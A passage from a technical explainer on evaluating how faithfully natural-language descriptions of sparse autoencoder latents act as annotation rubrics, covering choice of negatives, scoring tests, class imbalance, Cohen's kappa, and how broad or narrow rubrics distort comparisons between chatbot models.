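Paulo and colleagues found this pattern when they compared ways of choosing examples for the describing model. Descriptions written from the strongest activations were short and specific. They were better at excluding passages that did not activate the latent, but they missed more of the weak activations. Descriptions written from the whole range of activations missed fewer, but some were too broad to mean much. A test on the strongest activations alone would not have shown that the specific descriptions missed weak ones, and the researchers criticise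 earlier work for writing and testing descriptions on the same small part of the range.

The whole range of activations is the better choice for comparing models, because a weak activation in a reply counts as much towards the firing frequency as a strong one, at least when the threshold is zero.

### Which texts should the annotator reject?

The simplest negatives are random texts on which the latent doesn't fire, but these are usually too easy to reject. Suppose a latent fires only on texts about dogs and the rubric is "mentions an animal". The annotator accepts all 100 dog texts and perhaps 3 of 100 random ones, which gives an F1 of 0.99. Few random texts mention any animal, so they barely distinguish this rubric from "mentions a dog". If the negatives are instead 100 texts about cats, horses and wolves, the annotator accepts those too, and F1 drops to 0.67.

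Movva and colleagues use weakly activating texts as negatives. These are often related to the concept, so they are harder to reject than random texts. But the latent exceeds zero on all 200 texts, so a rubric that perfectly described when it exceeds zero would get a "yes" on every text and an F1 of 0.67. Their score therefore measures whether a description separates strong activations from weak ones, and it leaves out the large middle of the range.

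This suits their purpose of choosing between candidate descriptions. For 17 of 20 latents, the candidate with the highest F1 predicted restaurant ratings better than the one with the lowest. They also tried scoring candidates by how much of the variation in activation the annotations explained, across 100 top-activating and 100 random texts. Choosing by that score did not make the hypotheses significantly better or worse. So the choice of negatives may matter less for ranking descriptions than for estimating how faithful a single description is.

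Negatives can also be look-alikes, which resemble the concept but do not activate the latent. A researcher could find them with a keyword search, or by taking the non-activating texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the description. Paulo and colleagues mention that future scoring methods should improve how non-activating examples are selected. Look-alikes are the best way to find where a rubric fails, but they exaggerate how often it fails, since they are much rarer in ordinary replies. The animal rubric produced false positives on every look-alike but on only 3% of the random texts, and only the 3% figure can help estimate its precision on ordinary text.

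A study of two models needs at least one set of negatives (passages where the latent is inactive) drawn at random from those models' replies. Negatives from web pages or books will not show whether annotators using the rubric confuse an offer of further help with a polite goodbye, because few of them contain either.

### Passages or whole replies?

Paulo and colleagues show the judge passages of 32 tokens. This works for a latent that responds to a word or phrase, but no annotator could judge from 32 tokens whether a reply is organised as questions and answers. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to give poor descriptions of latents that depend on longer text, and leave those for future work.

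The length of each passage also affects which latents fire. When Paulo and colleagues ran 256 tokens at a time through Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents in one of its SAEs never fired in ten million tokens. With 1,024 tokens at a time, the length used to train the SAE, 5% never fired.

Longer texts are also more likely to contain stray firings. Suppose a latent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on any token for no reason a reader could detect. It will then fire this way in 0.3% of 32-token passages, 4% of 400-token replies and 18% of 2,000-token replies. An annotator will answer no for nearly all of these texts, so recall falls as texts get longer, even if the rubric perfectly describes every other firing. A score from short passages therefore doesn't apply to whole replies, and fidelity is worth computing separately for each model if one writes much longer replies than the other.

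### What the different scores test

Researchers have used descriptions in several ways to test how well they match a latent or neuron:

| Test | What the judging model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (Bills and colleagues) | Predicts the activation on every token | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection (Paulo and colleagues) | Decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | Share of correct answers |
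| Fuzzing (Paulo and colleagues) | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent | Share of correct answers |
| Strong against weak (Movva and colleagues) | Decides whether a text has the property | F1 on 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts |
| Clarity (Puri and colleagues) | Writes new texts that fit the description | How reliably the new texts activate the latent more than ordinary texts do |

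Simulation is the oldest of these measures. If a dog latent has the activations 0, 3.1, 0.4, 0 and 0 on "The dog chased a ball" and the simulating model predicts 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.99, since the difference in scale doesn't affect it. Simulation is much more demanding than annotating with a rubric, because the annotator never has to say which token carries the property or how strongly.

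Simulation is also slow and expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each with Llama 70B would cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600, or $18,700 with a version that works on models whose providers do not release prompt token probabilities. Because of the cost, researchers usually simulate only a few passages, and traditionally only ones that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues object that an SAE latent is inactive on more than 99.99% of passages, so recognising when it is inactive seems more important than predicting how strongly it activates. They argue that a description should work as a yes/no classifier, which is also what a rubric has to be. Puri and colleagues add that simulation tends to favour broad, high-level descriptions.

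Detection is the closest of these tests to grading with a rubric. Fuzzing looks similar but can give a very different score. Suppose a latent fires on the comma after an apology, and its description is "commas". In a fuzzing test, the judge accepts passages in which a comma is marked, rejects those in which another word is marked, and gets nearly everything right. In a detection test, the judge finds commas in almost every passage and does no better than chance. *Group-SAE* (2024), which uses both tests to compare ways of training SAEs, describes detection as applying to whole sequences and fuzzing to specific tokens. For turning descriptions into rubrics for whole replies, the detection score is the better one to check first.

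Human ratings, by contrast, seem to favour fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts that activated the latents, and compared these ratings with the automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the top rating on the scale was "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens", so the raters were judging tokens, which is what fuzzing measures. Two scores that need less compute did worse. The correlation was 0.32 for a score based on how similar the embeddings of the passage and the description are, and 0.34 for one based on how much the description helps a language model predict the passage.

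Scoring usually costs more than describing, even with the cheaper tests. In the study of language-specific latents, describing 540 latents cost about $5, and scoring the descriptions by detection and fuzzing cost about $45.

### Writing new text to fit the description

Tests on existing text can miss an error if the text contains no example that would reveal it. Puri and colleagues discuss a latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt", but has the description "belt". The texts that activate it strongly all contain the word "belt", and hardly any other text does, so the description does well on existing text. When a language model writes new sentences about belts, presumably most are about clothing, and the latent doesn't respond as the description predicts.

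Puri and colleagues' clarity score compares the latent's activations on such new texts with its activations on texts drawn at random from a large collection. If $q$ is the probability that a new text activates the latent more than a random one, the score is $|2q - 1|$. It is 1 if the new text always activates the latent more and 0 if it does so half the time. Ties need care because a latent often has an activation of zero on both texts. If each tie counts as one half toward $q$, a description whose new texts never activate the latent gets a score of 0, as long as the random texts don't activate it either.

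The random texts come from real data because a language model asked to avoid a concept may write strangely. Earlier generation tests often used only 5 to 20 texts, and sometimes restricted them to rigid sentence patterns.

A high clarity score means that texts fitting the description tend to activate the latent. A description that is too narrow can still score very well, because the score doesn't measure whether other texts activate the latent too. For example, "golden retrievers" would score well as a description of a latent for dogs, since new sentences about golden retrievers would all activate it. The new texts may also be unusually clear examples of the concept, so a rubric that works on them could still fail on the passing mentions and half-hearted disclaimers in real replies.

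Another kind of test is to change the latent's activation while the model is writing and check whether the described concept appears in the output. This is less relevant to grading, since the reader model usually hasn't written the replies. But Paulo and colleagues found a slight tendency for latents with low fuzzing scores to be easier to describe by their effect on the output. One of these latents makes Gemma write words related to reputation, and it activates where such words are likely to come next. Its detection score is only 0.6. Although the latent has a clear function, its activations would often disagree with the labels of an annotator looking for a property already in the text.

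### Swapping the latent and the annotator

Movva and colleagues use the latent as the reference, while Jiang and colleagues use the judge. Switching the reference turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, so precision and recall exchange values. F1 stays the same because it weights both kinds of error equally.

Scores from different papers can easily mislead a reader if one paper uses the annotator's ratings as the reference and another uses the latent's activations. Puri and colleagues use the judge's ratings as the reference and call their average precision "purity". Low purity means that the latent fires strongly on texts without the described concept. If the latent is the reference instead, the annotator wrongly rejected those texts, which lowers recall and means that the description is too narrow.

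### Why rare latents need more negatives

Nearly all of the tests above use similar numbers of firing and silent texts. Real replies are rarely so balanced. Suppose that an annotator says yes to 80% of the texts on which the latent fires, and wrongly says yes to 10% of those on which it is silent. The table compares a balanced sample of 200 texts with 10,000 replies of which 2% make the latent fire:

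| | Balanced sample | Latent fires on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires, annotator says yes (TP) | 80 | 160 |
| Latent fires, annotator says no (FN) | 20 | 40 |
| Latent silent, annotator says yes (FP) | 10 | 980 |
| Latent silent, annotator says no (TN) | 90 | 8,820 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

The annotator's error rates are the same in both columns. But in the second column the latent fires on only one reply in 50, so even a small false positive rate produces far more false positives than true positives. The latent did not fire on 86% of the replies that the annotator marked "yes".

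A researcher with a balanced sample can estimate the precision on ordinary replies from three numbers: the recall $r$, the false-positive rate $f$, and the share $\pi$ of ordinary replies on which the latent fires. The formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

This measure of agreement only works if the positives represent the latent's whole activation range and the negatives are a random sample of replies that don't activate it. Movva and colleagues' strongly and weakly activating texts don't meet that condition, and neither do negatives chosen to resemble the positives.

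The formula also shows that high precision on a rare latent requires a very low false-positive rate, which takes many negatives to verify. If a latent fires on 2% of replies and recall is 0.80, a precision of 0.80 requires a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. A hundred negatives are too few to establish this, because even if the annotator rejects all 100, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean a precision of about 0.35. Ruling out a rate above 0.4% takes roughly 750 random negatives without a single mistake. A hundred negatives would be much more informative for a latent that fires on a third of replies.

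### Agreement by chance

An annotator who says yes to every text has perfect recall, and their precision is $\pi$, the fraction of texts on which the latent fires. Their F1 is therefore $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 0.67 on a balanced sample ($\pi = 0.50$) but only 0.04 when the latent fires on 2% of texts. An F1 of 0.67 is thus no better than always saying yes on a balanced sample, but far better when the latent is rare.

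F1 can also rank annotators in the wrong order. Suppose a cautious annotator accepts 40 of the 100 firing texts in the balanced sample and none of the silent ones. This annotator's F1 is 0.57, lower than that of the annotator who always says yes, even though all 40 of the cautious annotator's "yes" answers were correct.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two annotators, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that one would expect if both sides gave the same number of "yes" answers as they did but distributed them at random:

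$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The cautious annotator agrees with the latent on 140 of 200 texts, so observed agreement ($p_o$) is 0.70. Expected agreement is 0.50, which gives a kappa of 0.40. An annotator who always says yes or always says no has a kappa of 0, whatever the share of firing texts.

Kappa still depends on how often the latent fires. For the annotator in the table, it is 0.70 on the balanced sample and 0.21 when the latent fires on 2% of replies. When firing is rare and most texts are negative for both the latent and the annotator, kappa is close to F1 and adds little. It is most useful on balanced samples, where F1 is inflated for annotators who answer "yes" too readily. Like F1, kappa stays the same if the latent and the annotator swap roles, so precision and recall are still needed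 to tell a broad rubric from a narrow one.

Chance correction also helps when comparing one annotator with another. Jin and colleagues had three people do the same prediction task as GPT-5-mini for 30 latents, and on average a person and the model gave the same answer on 97.3% of passages. That agreement would give a kappa of about 0.94 if both said yes for a third of the passages, but only about 0.31 if both said yes for one in fifty. In the example that Jin and colleagues print, five of the fifteen passages describe something round, so kappa is probably closer to 0.94, but they don't report it or the counts needed to compute it. The scores that people and GPT-5-mini gave to individual latents agreed less well, with an average correlation of 0.74. Each score comes from only 15 passages, so a single different answer can move it by almost 7 percentage points.

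## How closely do annotators and latents agree in practice?

On restaurant reviews, a language model given a good description of a latent separates strongly activating texts from weakly activating ones with an F1 of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for a bad description of the same latent. On short passages, a judge given a description correctly predicts whether the latent fires about nine times out of ten. Measured against topics that people have assigned to texts, F1 is between 0.47 and 0.67. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers built the tests, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse agreement.

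### Ten wordings for one latent

The clearest evidence that agreement depends on how a description is worded comes from Movva and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write ten descriptions for each of 20 latents from Yelp restaurant reviews. When GPT-4o-mini applied them to 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating reviews, the median F1 was 0.79 for the best description and 0.53 for the worst.

The lower figure looks worse than useless, because an annotator who answered "yes" to all 200 reviews would score 0.67. To see what it means, let $r$ be the share of strongly activating reviews that the annotator accepts and $f$ the share of weakly activating ones. With equal numbers of both,

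$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

If the annotator accepts strong reviews at least as often as weak ones, an F1 of 0.53 means $r$ is between 0.36 and 0.56. So a description with this score led GPT-4o-mini to reject roughly half of the reviews that activate the latent most. The score doesn't show whether the accepted reviews were the right ones. An annotator who accepts 40% of the strong reviews and 10% of the weak ones scores 0.53 and has a narrow but usable rubric. One who accepts 56% of each also scores 0.53, but isn't distinguishing strong reviews from weak ones.

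The star ratings suggest that many of the low-scoring descriptions were usable. The 20 worst descriptions together explained 61% of the variation in ratings across 10,000 held-out reviews, compared with 76% for the best. Twenty rubrics that always produced a "yes" would have explained none. A description can also miss what the latent responds to but name something else that matters to diners, in which case it would have a low F1 and still predict ratings well.

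The gap between 0.79 and 0.53 is probably somewhat larger than the true difference. With 200 reviews, the F1 of a single description has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. If ten equally good descriptions were each scored on a fresh sample of that size, the best would beat the worst by about 0.1 by chance. Most of the 0.26 gap is therefore likely to be real. But Movva and colleagues picked the winners using the same scores they report, so the winning descriptions would probably score slightly below 0.79 on new reviews.

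Wording also affected F1 more than any change the researchers made to the procedure. The most damaging of those changes lowered F1 by only 0.06, and making GPT-4o's output less or more random lowered it by an insignificant 0.01.

These small effects suggest that very bad descriptions are uncommon. If they were common, choosing the best of three would improve on a single attempt by much more than the measured 0.04. The usual description is probably fairly close to the best one, with an occasional failure among the ten. A researcher who writes only one description will normally be fine, but can't tell whether it is one of the failures unless someone scores it.

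Both models in these tests date from 2024. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o sometimes failed to produce a description, but Movva and colleagues thought models built for reasoning might do better. The scores are best taken as results for those two models, not as a limit on how well anyone can describe a latent.

### Replacing the latent with annotations

Another way to look for bad descriptions is to measure how much predictive power is lost when annotations replace activations. Movva and colleagues did this for the top 20 latents in three datasets. On restaurant reviews, the explained variation fell by 6 percentage points. On congressional speeches, where the task was to predict the speaker's party, they found no loss. On news headlines, the largest loss came earlier, when replacing the original embeddings with the SAE's latents lowered the AUC (the chance that a prediction ranks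 a random positive case above a random negative one) by 0.08.

They conclude from the speeches that their descriptions there are very faithful to the latents, but this doesn't quite follow. Suppose a latent fires on attacks on tax breaks for the wealthy, and its description leads the annotator to mark all complaints about inequality. The annotations might predict party as well as the latent does, even though the two agree on only some of the speeches. The result is good evidence that the descriptions work as hypotheses about party, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to the latents, since testing that requires comparing the annotations with the firings text by text.

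### Recovering topics that people had labelled

Movva and colleagues also tested their whole method on 11,979 Wikipedia articles and 21,149 congressional bills that people had already sorted into detailed topics, such as episodes of *The Simpsons* or the tax code. They marked a text as positive if it belonged to any of the five most common topics. They gave the method only this combined label, and it had to identify and describe the five topics. They repeated the Wikipedia test with 15 topics.

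GPT-4o-mini then applied each description to 2,000 held-out texts. The researchers paired descriptions with topics to maximize the overall correlation between the annotations and the human labels, and averaged the F1 scores of the pairs. The average was 0.58 for five Wikipedia topics, 0.47 for fifteen, and 0.67 for the bills. BERTopic, a method that clusters embeddings into topics, scored 0.48, 0.40, and 0.65. Two methods in which a language model proposes the hypotheses scored between 0.12 and 0.32.

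Two of the five Wikipedia descriptions matched their topics exactly. Of the others, one covered New York State highways, while the human topic included roads throughout the Northeast. Another covered historical battles without restricting them to those since 1800. The test compares descriptions with human labels and doesn't use the latent's firings, so such errors lower F1 even if the description fits its latent perfectly.

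These topics are also rare, which lowers the F1 scores. The five Wikipedia topics cover 15% of the articles, or about 3% each, so an annotator who always says yes would get an F1 of about 0.06. An annotator who accepts 80% of the articles on a topic and 3% of all other articles would get 0.58, the same as the measured average, but would get 0.87 on a balanced sample. The Wikipedia descriptions could therefore be better than the best restaurant descriptions, despite their lower scores.

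Movva and colleagues chose the describing model's example texts for Wikipedia in a way that favours the method. The example texts affect how specific the descriptions are, and they picked ones that would make the descriptions about as specific as the human topics. Someone looking for unknown differences between two chatbots couldn't do this, because they have no list of topics to match.

The test also had GPT-4o rate each description as the same as its human topic, related to it, or distinct from it, scored as 1, 0.5 and 0. On the bills, BERTopic scored higher than the SAE-based method on this rating (0.88 against 0.78) but slightly lower on F1. So a description that is closer to the human topic doesn't necessarily lead to better annotations.

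Jiang and colleagues assessed only the wording of latent descriptions in their own test with known answers. They compared film descriptions by genre and chat replies by tone, then had GPT-5 rate how similar the five leading latents' descriptions were to the known difference. The average rating was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. With SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller reader model, the averages were notably lower, and an SAE with about 65,000 latents did better than one with about 16,000. No annotator applied these descriptions to a text, so the ratings show that the SAE can help identify the right difference, but not how well anyone could count how often it appears in texts.

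### Chat replies, mixed text and biology abstracts

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues tested agreement under conditions closer to those in which people use rubrics. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every text in an ordinary sample instead of a balanced selection. They used three sets of 1,000 texts: GPT-5's replies to chat prompts, biology abstracts, and documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection. For each set, they drew 100 random latents that fired on more than 10% of the texts and compared the judge's answers with whether each latent fired.

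They ran this for two SAEs, one on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Llama 3.3 70B. To the best of their knowledge, the two SAEs have the same design, number of latents and training data. They also tried two kinds of description. Fresh descriptions came from ten texts where the latent fired and ten where it didn't, all from the set under study. Fixed descriptions were Goodfire's originals, which came from chat conversations.

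With fresh descriptions, the 70B reader model had a significantly higher median F1 than the 8B model on GPT-5's replies, but the two did not differ significantly on the abstracts or the Pile. Jiang and colleagues connect this to the training data, since GPT-5's replies resemble the conversations both SAEs were trained on. With fixed descriptions, the 70B model's scores were distributed similarly across all three sets. The 8B model's scores were also fairly stable, though more spread out.

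The second result is reassuring if you want to reuse existing descriptions, because descriptions written from chats did about as well on biology abstracts. But the scores could be stable and still mediocre. Jiang and colleagues conclude that raising F1 will take fundamental changes to SAEs rather than just a larger reader model.

The latents drawn from the 70B model's SAE may also have a higher median F1 on GPT-5's replies because they happened to fire on more of them. An annotator who always says yes scores 0.18 for a latent that fires on 10% of texts and 0.75 for one that fires on 60%, so more frequent firing could raise the median without any better descriptions. Reporting each latent's firing frequency beside its F1 would show whether they did fire more often. The two reader models also belong to different releases of Llama, so they differ in more than size.

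Many behaviours a developer would want to know about, such as a reply that gets stuck in a loop, probably fall well below the 10% cut-off, and we can infer little about them from the scores for common latents.

In a separate appendix, Jiang and colleagues give scores for individual latents. They wrote new descriptions and measured how often a language model used them to predict correctly whether the latent would fire on a chat reply. Some of the results were:

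| Description (shortened) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| References to color in programming or styling contexts | 100% |
| Attempting or making an effort to do something | 100% |
| References to web addresses (URLs) | 97.5% |
| Religious ceremonies, rituals and practices | 90% |
| German punctuation at the end of a sentence or phrase | 75% |
| Phrases that introduce or elaborate on an idea | 72.5% |

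Descriptions that name something specific tend to score higher, but "making an effort" is fairly abstract and got a perfect score. Every printed score is a multiple of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 texts per latent, so a difference between 75% and 85% would come from four texts. The list includes only latents that scored above 70%, because Jiang and colleagues wanted examples of good descriptions. Its average would therefore overstate how well descriptions do in general.

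These scores come from a study of how well a classifier can predict a latent's firing from an ordinary text embedding. To check whether the hard-to-predict latents were just bad ones that respond to several unrelated things, Jiang and colleagues scored new descriptions of some of the most and least predictable latents. The two groups' scores did not seem to differ significantly. So a latent that is hard to predict from an ordinary embedding can still have a good description, which is useful for finding differences that a search by general similarity would miss.

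Their work on retrieval runs the comparison in the opposite direction. It starts with a property described in words, has a judge mark the texts that have it, and then ranks the texts using relevant latents. On chat replies, average precision was 0.73 for replies that switch between languages and 0.53 for repetitive ones. It was only 0.16 for replies that ask the user a question, although the leading latent's description, "The assistant soliciting user opinion or input through questions", seems to fit. For brief replies, it was 0.43, and the leading latent was about "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", which users write and a brief reply need not contain.

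These four properties are not typical, because they are among those where the latents did much better or much worse than an embedding-based search. Jiang and colleagues also combined several latents for each property, so a poor ranking may not be due to the leading latent. Still, someone reading only the descriptions would have had little reason to expect much worse results for questions than for repetition.

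### People beside language models

The annotators in the tests described so far were all language models. Jin and colleagues compared people with GPT-5-mini. Three people with high-school-level English each made 450 predictions across 30 latents from two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, each person read the activating passages, wrote a description without being given the model's, and used it to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the latent.

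The three people's predictions matched GPT-5-mini's on 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the passages, which is strong agreement given that they were working from their own descriptions. These figures only measure agreement between annotators, though. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched the latents' actual firing less often, on 88% to 92% of passages, depending on the type of SAE.

These figures suggest that people and the model mostly made the same mistakes. If GPT-5-mini is wrong on 8% of passages and a person disagrees with it on less than 3%, that person must make the same mistake as the model on at least 5% of passages. Replacing the model with people could then have improved agreement with the latent by at most about three percentage points. This assumes that the 30 latents resemble the larger sample that produced the 92% figure, which is reasonable because they came from two of the same kinds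 of SAE.

Changing the language model made even less difference. When Jin and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5, the average for each type of SAE changed by less than 1 percentage point. Correlations between the two models' scores for individual latents ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. Correlations with people's scores were lower, from 0.63 to 0.86, so the average over many latents is more trustworthy than the score of any one.

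Three people and 30 latents are a small sample, and the task makes agreement easy. Most readers can tell whether a short passage mentions a round object. They may differ much more over whether a 400-token reply is condescending, and the results could then depend heavily on which person or model does the annotating.

### Which scores are comparable

Scores from the same test are comparable with each other. The best and worst Yelp descriptions faced the same task, as did the different types of SAE in the work of Jin and colleagues. Across tests, the numbers need at least the information in this table:

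| Test | Reference | Positive texts | Score | Score without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues, reviews, best of ten descriptions | Strong against weak activation | 50% | F1 0.79 | 0.67 (always yes) |
| The same, worst of ten | Strong against weak activation | 50% | F1 0.53 | 0.67 (always yes) |
| Movva and colleagues, five Wikipedia topics | Human labels | About 3% per topic | F1 0.58 | 0.06 (always yes) |
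| The same, fifteen topics | Human labels | About 2% per topic | F1 0.47 | 0.05 (always yes) |
| Movva and colleagues, five topics of bills | Human labels | About 5% per topic | F1 0.67 | 0.09 (always yes) |
| Jin and colleagues, short passages | Latent fires or not | A third in their printed example | Accuracy 0.88–0.92 | 0.67 (always no) |

The last row uses accuracy, which counts correct rejections, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. If a third of the passages are positive and the errors are evenly split between false positives and false negatives, an accuracy of 0.92 corresponds to an F1 of 0.88. That is still higher than 0.79, but telling whether a latent fires on a passage is usually easier than telling strong activations from weak ones.

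The score for the best-matching latent also depends on how many latents were searched. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) searched SAEs for image models to find the latent that best matches each attribute people had marked in the images, such as a striped belly on a bird. An SAE with more latents has more chances of a good match, even if none of its latents means anything, so they run the same search on an SAE with random weights and subtract its score.

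Picking the best match from many latents can greatly increase agreement by chance. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 1,000 texts, and each latent fires on 100 texts unrelated to the concept. A single latent will have an F1 of about 0.10, but the best of 65,536 such latents will have an F1 of about 0.23. Some chance agreement is therefore likely when searching a large SAE for the latent closest to a rubric. The restaurant test has a milder version of this problem because the latent is already fixed and there are only ten descriptions to choose from.

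Klotz and colleagues also score concepts that several latents share, using a method that would suit the merged hypotheses of Jiang and colleagues. They start with the latent that best matches the human labels, set aside the positive images it covers, and look for the latent that best matches the rest. They stop when adding another latent no longer improves F1, and count the concept as present if any of the chosen latents fires. This matched human labels consistently better than a single latent did. But a high F1 can come from attributes that merely tend to occur together. Larger SAEs matched the labels better, but tended to do worse when the researchers changed one attribute of an image and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected.

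## What happens when the rubric is too broad or too narrow?

A description's breadth can greatly affect how much of the variation in star ratings it explains, as one latent from the restaurant reviews shows. Movva and colleagues had ten candidate descriptions of this latent. The best, with an F1 of 0.79, was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds". The worst was more general and covered any review that mentions an attempt by the restaurant or its managers "to address or respond to a problem or complaint". GPT-4o-mini applied both descriptions to 10,000 new reviews. The billing description explained 10% of the variation in star ratings (R² = 0.10), and the general one explained 0.3% (R² = 0.003).

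The general version probably fails because it groups opposite kinds of review. A diner who argues with the manager over a double charge may leave one star, while a diner who gets an apology and a fresh bowl of soup may leave five. Both reviews mention a response to a complaint, so the group's average rating ends up close to the average of all reviews. Movva and colleagues describe a similar problem in congressional speeches. Earlier researchers had found that the phrase "oil companies" marks Democratic speakers, but a reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether the speaker is praising or attacking the companies. The corresponding HypotheSAEs hypothesis removes this ambiguity by specifying criticism of oil companies.

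The general version also isn't simply a wider circle drawn around the billing version. If a restaurant overcharges someone and then ignores every email, the review is about a billing dispute but mentions no attempt to respond. So the general wording is too broad in one way and too narrow in another. (Movva and colleagues call its correlation with ratings not significant. That is odd, because 0.3% of the variation across 10,000 reviews would normally pass a significance test, but the effect is negligible either way.)

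A low R² doesn't always mean a bad rubric. Reviews that mention food poisoning have ratings 2.32 stars lower than other reviews, yet this hypothesis explains only 2% of the variation. Reviews that criticize the service, staff or management are rated lower by a similar amount, 2.25 stars, but that hypothesis explains 61%. Presumably far fewer reviews mention food poisoning, so even a large gap in ratings accounts for little of the variation. Comparisons of two models use the frequency difference instead of R², and the effect of breadth on that difference is easy to calculate.

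### How errors shrink a difference between two models

Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of a model's replies, and the annotator has a recall of $s$ and a false-positive rate of $f$. The share of all replies that get a "yes" is then

$$m = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for models A and B, the leading $f$ cancels when we subtract one model's share from the other's:

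$$m_A - m_B = (s-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

The annotator's errors therefore shrink the difference to $s - f$ times its true size. For example, a latent might fire on 30% of A's replies and 10% of B's. With a broad rubric, the annotator might catch nearly every firing ($s = 0.98$) but also accept many other replies ($f = 0.30$). With a narrow one, the annotator might miss most firings ($s = 0.40$) and accept almost nothing else ($f = 0.01$).

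| | Model A | Model B | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 30.0% | 10.0% | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| "Yes" with the broad rubric | 50.4% | 36.8% | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| "Yes" with the narrow rubric | 12.7% | 4.9% | 7.8 | 2.6 |

The broad rubric preserves more of the difference between the models' rates than the narrow one does, but less of the ratio. Someone who reads the broad result would think the behaviour is common in both models and somewhat more common in A, while the narrow result would lead them to think it is fairly rare in both, but they would be nearly right that A does it three times as often. The rubrics have similar F1 scores, 0.62 for the broad one and 0.56 for the narrow one, given equal numbers of replies from each model.

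Both rubrics detect the difference between the models equally well. The broad rubric leaves a larger gap, but it also adds noise because many of its "yes" answers have nothing to do with the latent. With 1,000 replies from each model, treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points for the broad rubric and 1.3 for the narrow one, so both differences are about 6.2 standard errors from zero.

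The narrow rubric works better for rare behaviours. If the latent fires on 3% of A's replies and 1% of B's, the broad rubric still wrongly flags about 30% of the remaining replies. With 5,000 replies from each model, the measured difference would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero with the broad rubric and 3.0 with the narrow one. For a rare failure, such as a reply stuck in a loop, false positives are therefore a bigger concern than missed cases.

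### When the errors differ between the models

The formula above can only shrink a difference, never reverse it, as long as the annotator accepts firing replies more often than silent ones. But this depends on the errors being the same for both models, and there is often little reason to expect that. The general formula, with the same recall for both, is

$$m_A - m_B = s(p_A - p_B) + f_A(1-p_A) - f_B(1-p_B)$$

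Suppose the latent fires on offers of further help, but the rubric is "The reply ends on a friendly note". Model A rarely ends on a friendly note without offering help, so $f_A$ is 0.05. Model B often signs off with "Good luck!" without offering help, so $f_B$ is 0.40. The latent fires on 30% of A's replies and 10% of B's, and $s$ is 0.98. The annotator then says yes to 32.9% of A's replies and 45.8% of B's. The latent fires three times as often on A's replies, but someone reading the grades would conclude that B offers help more often. In this example, the measured difference between the models changes sign once $f_B$ exceeds about 0.26.

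F1 doesn't reveal this problem. Pooled across both models, it is 0.66, slightly higher than the 0.62 of the broad rubric in the table, which got the direction right. Here it matters which model the false positives come from, and pooled F1 doesn't separate them by model.

A narrow rubric can also distort comparisons between models if the annotator's recall differs between them. Several of the criteria that Jiang and colleagues produced for Grok-4 quote typical phrases, such as "let me know" and "not spot-on", which probably come from Grok-4's own replies. An annotator who treated these phrases as requirements would catch the behaviour more often in Grok-4 than in a model that words it differently. Suppose two models both ask for clarification in 30% of their replies, and the annotator catches 80% of one model's requests and 20% of the other's. With a false-positive rate of 1% for both, the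 measured rates are 24.7% and 6.7%, an 18-point difference even though the models behave alike. Jiang and colleagues instruct their judge to count implicit signs too, so it probably didn't read the phrases that strictly. Still, an annotator using a criterion written from one model's outputs is likely to find the behaviour more easily in that model.

Their results also show how much wording can matter on real replies. They used three methods to generate hypotheses about how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B differs from nine other models. One method used the SAE. In the other two, which served as baselines, a language model listed differences between replies and then either clustered or summarised them. All three methods produced a hypothesis that GPT-OSS-120B uses a lot of tables. The SAE's version, which describes a table with vertical bars and header separators, gave a difference of 38.1 points over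 the runner-up. The clustering version, which requires the reply to use tables "consistently and extensively", gave 34.6 points. The summarising version, which combined tables with numbered sections and clear headings, gave only 7.7 points.

The 7.7-point difference could be small because the judge accepted any structured reply, which is too broad since most chatbots use headings, or because it required tables, numbered sections and headings all at once, which is too narrow. Either reading would shrink the difference, and we can't tell from the published number which one the judge followed. The judge seems fairly consistent, since the two baselines' nearly identical hypotheses about short "TL;DR" summaries scored 16.6 and 16.8 points.

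A broader rubric can change which model ranks second. On offering further help, Grok-4 led GPT-5 by about 46 points with both the SAE's wording and the clustering one. The summarising version also counted replies that anticipate the user's needs or possible ambiguities. With that wording, Grok-4's lead fell to 17.7 points, and the runner-up was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The extra behaviours are apparently more common in Qwen's replies than in GPT-5's, so the false-positive rate differs between the two models.

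### A limit on the damage

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far a rubric's result can stray from the latent's. Let $Z$ be 1 if the latent fires on a text and 0 if it doesn't, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text has the described property, and let $Y$ be the outcome of interest, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They define the separation score of the latent as

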